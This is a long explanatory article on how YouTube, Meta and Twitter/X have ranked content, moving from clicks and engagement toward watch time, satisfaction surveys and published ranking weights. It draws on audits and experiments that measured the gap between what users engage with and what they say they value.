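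In a longer description, Meta refers to more than 100 prediction models, some trained on user surveys. A predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's position, though this signal once earned five points. The models also predict how many extra comments, likes and shares a post will get if the user shares it, which is close to the earlier downstream scoring. Meta does not publish the weights.

Meta also announced a new approach to political content in January 2025. Under *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, the company treats political posts "more like other types of content" and may again recommend them from accounts people don't follow. The policy does not specify how much a predicted comment on such a post now counts.

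## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

Facebook adjusted the points inside one score, whereas YouTube has changed what it counts several times. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, recalled in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog that the 2008 system ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone much the same list, and that few people watched the videos on it. YouTube then moved to predicted clicks, then to minutes watched in 2012, and, starting in 2016, to viewers' own ratings of what they had seen. Each of the last two changes addressed a known failure of the previous proxy.

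### What clicks rewarded

When Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team valued views above everything else and had trained its system to maximize clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes the result for someone looking for footage of a recent fight. The thumbnail (a video's preview image) showed a punch and the title advertised a knockout, but the video showed a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer kept trying other videos, and each disappointment added a view, so a failed search could score better than a successful one.

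YouTube creators learned to exploit this. Some added five seconds of lewd or graphic footage to a video so they could use one frame as the thumbnail, according to Digital Trends. A YouTube spokesperson told the site that tests had convinced the company this was a bad experience and that users "might not come back".

### The switch to watch time in 2012

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose watch time as the goal. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post that retells the investor John Doerr's account, says Goodrow needed six months to persuade them. On 15 March 2012 YouTube began to suggest videos that people kept watching instead of those they only opened. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. One creator who had quit his job to make videos phoned Goodrow to say he could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow considered the videos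 misleading. That October YouTube also began using watch time to rank search results.

YouTube explained its reasoning to creators in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012). If people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found", and more viewing also brings in more revenue. YouTube was using watch time as a proxy for both satisfaction and revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues say the switch lowered clicks in the short run and raised retention in the long run. Their source, Goodrow's 2021 post, gives only the fall in views. Goodrow did tell Business Insider that watch time rose significantly and that just as many people visited the site as before, but a steady number of visitors is not a rise in retention.

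Even the rise in watch time is less clear than YouTube's account suggests. The company reported that total viewing time increased immediately, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012) says that total time on the site had fallen along with views, while the average time per video had grown from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That 17% gain is too small to offset a 20% fall in views, which would take a 25% gain. The two accounts may cover different months or count different things. By about 2015 YouTube was reporting that watch time was growing 50% a year, so the switch can hardly have done lasting harm, though nobody outside the company can say how much of the growth it caused.

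### Minutes per impression

Google engineers published the design of the watch-time system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016). The system ranks videos by expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video's thumbnail to one person). It does so because, according to a 2017 summary of the paper, ranking by clicks promotes videos that people do not finish.

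Expected watch time is the probability of a click multiplied by the average minutes watched after a click. To predict it, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method that learns the odds of an event (here, the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without a click). *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains that they gave each impression without a click a weight of 1 in the training data and each click a weight equal to the time watched. The model then learns total watch time divided by the number of impressions without a click. Because most impressions do not lead to a click, this is close to watch time per impression.

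Suppose YouTube shows each of three invented videos to 1,000 people.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Minutes per impression | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading fight clip | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 50/900 = 0.06 |
| Bread recipe, 6 minutes long | 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.20 | 200/960 = 0.21 |
| Same recipe, padded to 20 minutes | 35 | 9 | 315 | 0.32 | 315/965 = 0.33 |

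Switching from clicks to watch time moves the fight clip from first place to last, as YouTube intended. But it also moves the padded recipe above the short one, even though the padded version teaches nothing more and its average viewer leaves before the halfway point. The padded recipe needs an average watch time of only 5.7 minutes to rank higher.

In a 2012 post, YouTube warned creators that making a video longer would not necessarily increase its watch time, because viewers get bored and leave. That is true, but padding still increases watch time when the people who stay watch long enough to make up for those who leave or never click. Chen, in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022), recalls from working at YouTube that optimizing watch time "led to longer videos for the sake of longer videos". It also led to clicks on videos with racy thumbnails, which the 2012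 change was supposed to stop. The probability of a click is still one of the formula's two parts, so a racy thumbnail helps any video that can hold some of the people it attracts.

### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012 YouTube set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. By its own count people were then watching over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day. YouTube's leaders were now trying to increase the same quantity that its ranking system maximized, whereas at many companies, including Facebook, the topline metric differs from the ranking score. *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, an April 2019 Bloomberg report by Mark Bergen carried in the Daily Herald, says the company rewrote its recommendation engine to reach the goal. Asked at a conference how engineers choose what to maximize, Paul Covington,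 who had co-written the 2016 paper, said, "It's kind of a product decision", meaning that another division picked the metric and his team increased it.

YouTube reached a billion hours of daily watch time in October 2016. Goodrow (2017), in *You know what's cool?*, wrote that the milestone "represents the enjoyment of the fantastically diverse videos that creative people make". Some of that watch time surely did reflect enjoyment, but perhaps not all of it.

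Bergen spoke to more than twenty current and recent YouTube employees. Some engineers used the term "bad virality" for troublesome videos that spread widely without breaking any rule. In 2016 Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules, but leave them on the site. YouTube's head of policy rejected the idea. Around early 2018 an employee treated "alt-right" videos as a category of their own and found that their engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. One person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing the experiment.

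Engagement nearly became the basis of creators' pay as well. In October 2017, Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive at the time, proposed paying creators according to how many people watched and for how long, even if no ads ran on their videos. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused, partly because he feared it would feed people more of what they already believed, according to two people familiar with the exchange. Another person said the plan was too complicated.

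YouTube disputes that sensational videos did especially well. A spokeswoman told Bergen that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post that YouTube had seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are on average more engaging than others. He said people upload many more videos claiming the Earth is flat than videos saying it is round, but the flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average. He also argues that borderline videos lose YouTube money, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them.

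These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Goodrow is describing the average video, while the employees were worried about the successful ones. Thousands of flat-Earth videos that nobody watches will pull the average down. Total watch time also gives a small group of devoted viewers a lot of weight, so a category that displeases most people can still contribute heavily to a billion hours. In January 2019, YouTube adopted something close to Zunger's proposal. The time US viewers spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to then fell by 70%. Most of that viewing had therefore depended on YouTube choosing to recommend the videos, which weakens any claim that it simply reflected what viewers went looking for.

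### The tabloid-video test

YouTube had already found that it could demote sensational videos without a lasting loss of watch time. In 2015 its staff noticed tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and lowered their ranking. Cunningham and colleagues, quoting Goodrow's account in Doerr's book, report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group for whom the ranking had not changed. In his 2021 post, Goodrow says watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months.

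A source told Business Insider at about that time that YouTube's daily watch time had passed 500 million hours, so half a percent was about 2.5 million hours a day. Launch tests usually last a week or two, and a team that decided based on the result at that point would probably have dropped the change.

The most likely explanation is that people clicked on the tabloid videos, were disappointed, and gradually came to expect less of their home page. Once the videos were gone, people took time to notice the improvement. This is good evidence for the platforms' argument that disappointed users gradually leave, but weaker evidence that the change made viewers better off, because YouTube measured the change's success in watch time.

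### From a few answers to everyone's ratings

By 2021 Goodrow was more critical of watch time than he had been in 2017. He wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. A spokeswoman said YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*).

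The survey asks a viewer to rate a video from one to five stars, and asks why if the rating is very low or very high. YouTube counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. In the bread example, suppose 90% of the minutes on the short recipe come from viewers who would give it four or five stars, compared with 50% for the padded one. The short recipe then has 180 valued minutes and the padded one has 158, so the short recipe ranks first again.

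Hardly anyone answers the surveys. YouTube told Bergen that it receives millions of responses a week, but it already had 4 billion views a day in 2012. Even ten million responses a week would have covered only one in 2,800 of those views. Like other platforms, YouTube therefore uses a model to predict the missing ratings. Its engineers test the model by comparing its predictions with survey answers they kept out of the training data.

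People who answer surveys also differ from people who don't. Suppose 100 fans would give a video five stars and 900 other viewers would give it two. If 10% of the fans respond but only 1% of the others, YouTube gets ten fives and nine twos, an average of about 3.6, when the true average is 2.3. A standard correction weights each answer by one divided by the response rate for that kind of viewer. Each fan's answer then counts ten times and each of the other answers a hundred times, which restores the average of 2.3. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a paper by Google researchers, describes work on this problem in a large industrial system that uses predicted satisfaction in its ranking.

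*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) explains how predictions of this kind affect the order of videos on YouTube. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, one neural network predicts signs of engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and signs of whether the viewer is satisfied, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. A separate part of the network estimates how much of a video's past success came from its position on the page, since people are more likely to click on videos near the top.

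The system then combines the predictions by what the paper calls "weighted multiplication". The paper doesn't print the formula, but a common version is:

score = p(click)^a × (predicted minutes)^b × (predicted rating)^c

The exponents a, b and c are the weights. If all three are 1, a video with a predicted rating of two stars gets half the score of an otherwise identical video with four. It can still rank higher if people are likely to watch it for more than twice as long. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction. In effect, the engineers were deciding how much extra watch time makes up for a lower rating, and YouTube has never published that rate.

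### When viewers are satisfied with the wrong things

Like watch time, satisfaction ratings have the weakness of coming mostly from people who chose the video. Bergen and Shaw reported that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told them that a score based on viewers' feedback relies on the false assumption that extremist videos will get a bad reception from their own audience. Organized groups can also push ratings down, as when masses of users disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest its policies for creators.

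Goodrow concedes that someone may be very happy with a video that says the Earth is flat, but he writes that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. For news and similar subjects, the company pays evaluators to judge whether a video is accurate and whether its source has a good reputation. It trains models to extend these judgements to the whole site, then promotes videos rated authoritative and demotes borderline ones. In 2021, Goodrow told Tubefilter that satisfaction was the most important thing "after responsibility".

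This is a sensible fix, but it isn't based on what viewers say they value. It also applies unevenly. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive since 2023, said on the New York Times podcast *The Interview* in March 2026 that it would be "presumptuous for us to judge" which entertainment is high quality.

### What YouTube optimizes now

On its current help page, YouTube says its recommendation system has two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Mohan said much the same in the interview, shortly before a California jury found YouTube and Meta negligent over addictive features. Todd Beaupré, who explains the recommendation system to creators, told them in 2025 that the company looks beyond what viewers do and asks "how do they feel", Search Engine Journal reported. He has also said that YouTube avoids basing recommendations on any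 single signal, according to OutlierKit, a company that sells analytics to creators.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best technical account of the second goal. It describes a system that YouTube uses on its home page, beside videos and in Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos. The system learns how to combine the predictions instead of relying on a fixed formula. For each video, it estimates a "lift", which is the satisfaction the viewer would later get after clicking on the video, minus what they would get after leaving the page without clicking. It then multiplies the lift by p(click)/(p(click) + p(leave)).

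The subtraction matters because a viewer who leaves one page may find something better on another. When the engineers set the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction from recommendations beside videos rose by 0.2%, but the company's overall measure fell by 0.46%. The gain came from drawing viewers away from better choices elsewhere on the site.

The first version of the system raised the overall measure of satisfaction by 0.21%, and a refinement added 0.66%. YouTube launched both changes because of these small gains. The term "long-term" needs some qualification, since the system learns from the past few days of each user's activity and the tests ran for weeks. The effect of the tabloid videos took more than three weeks to appear.

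While its ranking moved away from clicks, YouTube made its public view count easier to raise. Since 31 March 2025, a Short has gained a view every time it starts to play or loops, whereas previously someone had to watch for a certain number of seconds. YouTube kept the older count under the name "engaged views" and still uses it to decide what creators earn, so the change need not affect what people see. But the most visible number on a Short is now a poor guide to interest, because each Short starts automatically when a user swipes to it. In about 2015, Goodrow had been frustrated by comparisons with Facebook, which counted a view after three seconds, longer than a Short now needs.

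### Closer to value, or better at predicting return?

The 2012 switch to watch time almost certainly brought the proxy closer to what viewers wanted. Ranking by clicks had rewarded videos that people clicked on but didn't want, such as a man talking in his living room when they had searched for a fight. Surveys went further by giving YouTube information that behaviour alone could not supply, since a person can watch all of a padded recipe video and still give it two stars.

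But each rating covers only one video. A viewer might honestly give four stars to each of twenty videos and still regret the evening, and YouTube would record every minute as valued. Goodrow, for example, complained that he could have spent his late nights doing something better, and a question about the video he had just watched would not have picked that up. YouTube has sometimes asked people to rate their whole experience that day, which comes closer to measuring that regret, but Cunningham and colleagues found that few ranking changes affect these answers enough for a test to detect.

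YouTube has not published an example of a change it kept because viewers were more satisfied, even though they permanently watched less or came back less often. Such a change would be the clearest evidence that it values their satisfaction for its own sake. In 2012 it accepted fewer views and reported more watch time, and in the tabloid test watch time fell for a few weeks and then recovered. We would expect these results equally from a company that cares about its viewers and from one that has learned to predict their return more accurately.

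## Twitter and X: comparing what people engage with and what they say they want

Even a company that only wants to please its users can struggle to tell what they want, because a viewer may give every video four stars and still regret the evening. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl, but the guest may love chips or may be hoping that the host will put them out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

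Twitter, which became X in July 2023, is a good place to study this mismatch because outside researchers have compared what its users engage with to what they say they want, and the company has published some of its ranking weights.

### One user, two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who looks at one item after another, with two selves sharing control. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user continues to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content.

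The reflective self gets a value of v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item it stays interested with probability q, so its interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The impulsive self may then keep the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring the reflective self nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two phases gives:

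items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 1.5 and W is 1, and that a platform tries several versions of its feed.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Items the reflective self wanted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 6.5 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 10 | 2 |
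| Even more moreish | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise the session from 10 items to 13. One makes the user better off and the other cuts the user's value by more than half, but a platform that tested them on session length would approve both. In the last row, a visit would last 19 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the reflective self never opens the app. The paper proves that if a platform can change only moreishness, the feed with the most engagement gives the user a net value of exactly zero.

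This weakens the platforms' argument that disappointed people gradually leave. In the table, the user keeps coming back while the net value falls from 5 to almost nothing, and then quits "cold turkey". Real users differ, so some would quit earlier, which would warn the company, but counting returning users would still miss most of the loss in value.

Moreish content is not always bad, since a gripping post may also be more valuable. If value rises with moreishness, increasing both helps the user up to a point, after which engagement keeps growing while net value falls. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues also depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences. This is a philosophical choice, and someone who enjoys an aimless hour might disagree with it.

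### The audit of February 2023

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want in the feeds of 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, covering the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, such as how angry its author seemed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

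The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They tested 26 outcomes and corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed had these effects, in SD:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
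| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also showed tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). Ranked tweets made readers happier, but also angrier, more anxious and sadder. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, reasoning that a company testing for retention would favour pleasant feelings.

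If these ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. Users would want the ranked tweet more only about 52% of the time, or 45% if both were political. So the ranking changed how angry the tweets were much more than it changed how much users wanted them.

The gain of 0.06 SD is small for a system that can choose among so many tweets. By the breeder's equation, picking the top 10% of tweets by a score that correlates with people's wishes at only 0.034 would produce the same gain. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 for predicted survey answers, and picking tweets by a score that accurate would gain about six times as much. This comparison is rough, partly because the ranked feed also included tweets from accounts people did not follow, which they may have wanted less to begin with.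 But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement is a good stand-in for what people want to see.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person, from the ten tweets out of roughly twenty that the person most wanted. It was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but it showed people more agreement with their own views. Nearly all of the drop in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

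That third feed shows what people would pick from a small and unusual set of tweets, because Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of them. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from political opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats. Answering questions about twenty tweets is tiring and unlike ordinary scrolling.

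### Do survey answers show what people value?

The audit supports a conclusion about people's values only if their answers reflect those values. People might say they don't want angry political tweets because it sounds respectable.

Each person rated both feeds, so a general tendency to give agreeable answers would mostly cancel out. But the ranked feed contained more angry tweets, so embarrassment about enjoying them would lower that feed's ratings more. The true gain for all tweets could then be larger than 0.06 SD, and the loss for political tweets smaller than 0.18 SD.

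The third feed gives some reason to doubt that embarrassment explains the whole result. People who mainly wanted to look fair-minded would have turned down attacks on either side, but users mostly turned down attacks on their own. Partisans may see nothing embarrassing in attacking the other side, though, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

People can also answer sincerely without describing what they themselves enjoy. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) finds that young adults clearly distinguish between content that draws engagement and content that an ideal feed should put first. Their choices partly reflected what they thought other people should see. For example, someone may say that a feed should contain more foreign news because they think it is good for the public, even if they would seldom read it. That answer expresses a value,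 but a platform that responds by filling this person's own feed with foreign news may be misreading it.

A better test is whether following people's stated preferences leaves them more satisfied afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with those based on what they ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But with the second kind, they felt their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. This suggests that ideal preferences reflect something people value, since following them improved how people judged the service. The weakness is that the inclination to return is also self-reported, and a company would want to see whether people actually came back.

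The results do not support treating either measure as the truth. People enjoyed the "actual" recommendations more, and a company would lose that benefit by ranking only on ideals. But the survey answers contain information that clicks lack, and the audit's finding on political tweets is probably right about the direction of the effect, even if the size is uncertain.

### Turning the ranking on and off

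The audit compared tweets at one moment. Measuring how a ranked feed affects people over time requires changing their feeds and waiting, which Twitter did by keeping a group of users on a chronological feed for years. That group had about 38% fewer tweet impressions. Milli and colleagues also cite internal tests in which ranking led people to spend more time on the platform.

A 38% fall is, on its own, as ambiguous as the 13-item sessions in the two-selves model. People with chronological feeds might have left because they were bored or because they had caught up with their friends.

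Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between a ranked feed (the default) and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active US users, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

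Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. About 82% of them used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their political views also became more conservative. They gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime (by 0.11 SD), were more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable (0.08 SD), and held more pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine (0.12 SD).

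Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and political views did not change. The group that had the algorithm switched off was about three times as large as the group that had it switched on, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Meta's 2020 experiments also replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones and found no change in political attitudes.

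Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts. Of the people who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Someone who later returns to a chronological feed still follows those accounts and sees their posts. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may be different kinds of people.

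In the 2023 audit, the algorithm had helped people find some of the accounts that filled their chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out this influence. It also doesn't account for authors who had already learned to write what the ranking rewards. Both omissions could make the measured gap smaller than the total effect of ranking by engagement.

Neither switch significantly changed people's well-being or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel toward their own party than toward the other. If engagement were a good proxy for what people value, a feed that raised it might have left them a little more satisfied, and if the feed were as harmful as some critics say, leaving it should have helped. But life satisfaction depends on much more than one app, and seven weeks is short, so the study could easily have missed a small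 effect in either direction.

The lack of an effect on polarization seems to conflict with the audit, in which people felt worse about their opponents immediately after reading ranked tweets, but those feelings may fade within hours. A more targeted experiment did find an effect on affective polarization when researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X's ranked feed. The amount of hostility may therefore matter more than whether posts are ranked by an algorithm or shown chronologically. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes.

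### What Twitter counted in 2023

Twitter published the code for its feed on 31 March 2023. The weights were not in the code, because the company changes them often and stores them separately, but Twitter released them as well. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called this the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

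A retweet was worth 1 point and a like half a point. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, cites a reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a reply was worth 27 retweets and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. The example in the opening section uses 13.5 for a reply, half of Allen's figure. The figures may differ because Twitter had already updated the file once, as Narayanan noticed.

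He approved of two features of the formula. It gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", so people could improve their feeds by complaining. It also did not seem to include a prediction of whether someone would pause on a tweet while scrolling, a signal that rewards posts people can't help staring at. According to Milli and colleagues, the formula did include staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, but that takes more intention than a pause.

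Replies are rare, but their large weight can make them dominate a post's score. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and the researchers labelled the values expressed in posts in the participants' feeds. The accounts that participants followed tended to post things that matched their values, but the posts that the algorithm amplified tended to go against those values.

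Replies seem to be an important reason for the mismatch between what people engage with and what they value. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the mismatch appeared in replies, though they made up only 6.8% of participants' interactions. Users often replied to posts to argue with them, and the algorithm then showed them more posts like them. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but the study could not determine why.

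Replies can supply a large share of the points even at 6.8% of interactions. If all the other interactions were likes, at half a point each, replies would supply about 66% of the points at 13.5 points per reply, and 42% at 5 points per reply. Nobody outside the company knows which weights applied when the researchers collected the feeds in September and October 2024. Their study was also observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch.

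The questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of what people want. Someone who values tolerance may still want to know what intolerant politicians are saying. Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably care about seeing diverse content, which the 19 values may not capture. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) also reports his warning that a feed built on people's own values could mostly echo their tastes, a problem that also appeared in the 2023 audit.

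### "Unregretted" time

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, later described the company's goal as maximizing "unregretted" user time. Unlike most topline metrics, this goal excludes time that people regret spending.

In the two-selves model, unregretted time would be the time when the reflective self is still interested. The original feed and the more moreish one each produce 10 items' worth, and the more interesting feed produces 13. A company that maximized this number would choose the more interesting feed, but it would have no reason to avoid the more moreish one, because the goal doesn't subtract regretted minutes.

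Regret is hard to measure because a log of the 13 items looks the same in both cases. The company would have to ask people or find some behaviour that reveals regret. In May 2026, X listed 15 actions that its ranking model predicts, from likes and replies to blocks and reports. None of them is a survey answer. The closest is "not interested", which a user can click on a post they dislike but is unlikely to click on the fortieth pleasant post of the night. The list also includes "dwell", the kind of passive signal that Narayanan was glad not to see in 2023. The published formula does not include regret, though X may use surveys to judge changes or set weights without saying so.

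### How X ranks posts in 2026

According to Social Media Today, X never updated the code it published in 2023. Musk says the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025. The system X describes uses a single model to make predictions from a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, with no hand-written rules for deciding which posts are relevant to that user. Each post's score does not depend on the other posts being considered.

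This makes the system simpler, but the model then learns what is relevant to people almost entirely from what they have done. If someone often argues with posts they dislike, the model can learn from that history to predict accurately that they will argue with another, and only the weights and the negative signals can keep that prediction from raising the post's score.

The code that X released in January 2026 left out the weights, and researchers told Engadget that it did not give them the kind of transparency they needed (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). In August, X added the weights it was using. The new figures in the list below come from a Russian trade-press article on the release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The 2023 figure for reporting a post comes from *X just open sourced its algorithm*, in the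 newsletter helloai.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27, later 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

Quoting a post or sending it in a private message also adds 5 points in the 2026 version, and following the author adds 4. Choosing "Not interested" subtracts 43.2 points, blocking the author subtracts 31.2, and muting the author subtracts 58.8.

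The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, as X explained in a note it added the day after the release. Some people had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Even if it were exactly a thousandth as likely, the report term would subtract 0.234 points for every 0.5 the like term adds, offsetting less than half of it.

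X then adjusts the scores. It multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author to as little as a quarter. It drops posts older than 48 hours, boosts some new authors, and spreads out similar posts. According to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*, Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said the company published the code so that people could audit and criticize it, and that it wants to build a system people like and trust.

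### Which findings may be out of date

All three studies used feeds that predate the current system. Milli and colleagues collected theirs in February 2023, before Twitter published any weights. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment that summer, and Epstein and colleagues gathered their data in the autumn of 2024. The exact effect sizes, such as 0.47 SD for anger, may therefore not describe X today.

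The finding about replies is the most likely to be out of date. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026, confirming that the algorithm had once favoured replies but saying it no longer did. Bier called the reply predictor the largest cause of "ragebait" and said that in July X had multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by a user's friends, reducing ragebait by an order of magnitude. This remedy is much like Facebook's closeness multiplier, and arguments among friends would still score well. Bier gave no data, but the statement supports the researchers' explanation of how angry replies had shaped the feed.

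The political shift that Gauthier and colleagues found depended on what people were posting in 2023 and whom the algorithm promoted, so it could now be larger, smaller or absent. Their explanation for why the shift lasted depends less on the ranking weights, because any ranked feed that introduces people to accounts they then follow will keep some influence after they switch it off.

X has kept changing the weights since August. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code from around the start of December 2026, puts a like at 0.708 points and "not interested" at −55.72. The penalty now equals about 79 likes, down from about 86, though the raw number looks harsher than before. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. X states in a note that predicted replies to such posts do not count in ranking, but Mick could not confirm that X had switched this on.

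Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long post takes more intention than pausing on one, so giving more weight to finished posts could help careful writers who attract few replies. Viewing time alone is a riskier measure because it rises when posts become more compulsive as well as when they become more interesting.

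## Facebook's long experiments: engagement against people coming back

People who keep seeing posts they don't want may eventually stop opening the app. This is the platforms' best defence of ranking by engagement, and Cunningham gives the fullest version of it. Company leaders want retention more than engagement, and would accept fewer daily users now if they were confident of having more later. Outsiders rarely see this preference because most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so they can't tell from a launch which of the two managers based the decision on.

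On this view, engagement is useful but captures only first impressions. A first impression is enough to judge a joke or a photo, but not a striking claim about a vaccine, which may turn out to be false. Cunningham compares ranking such claims by engagement to selling apples by their looks, which would leave us with beautiful apples that have little taste. Newspapers don't print whichever headline would sell the most copies today, because disappointed readers would buy fewer copies later. A platform that tracks retention has the same reason not to show people whatever gets the most engagement today.

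Jonathan Stray, a recommender researcher at Berkeley, says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that there is "a pretty good argument" that when people return to a product for months or years, they are getting something out of it, not just the company.

### Taking the ranking away

In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Cunningham thinks the effect was probably still growing when the experiment ended. In a similar Facebook experiment in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling.

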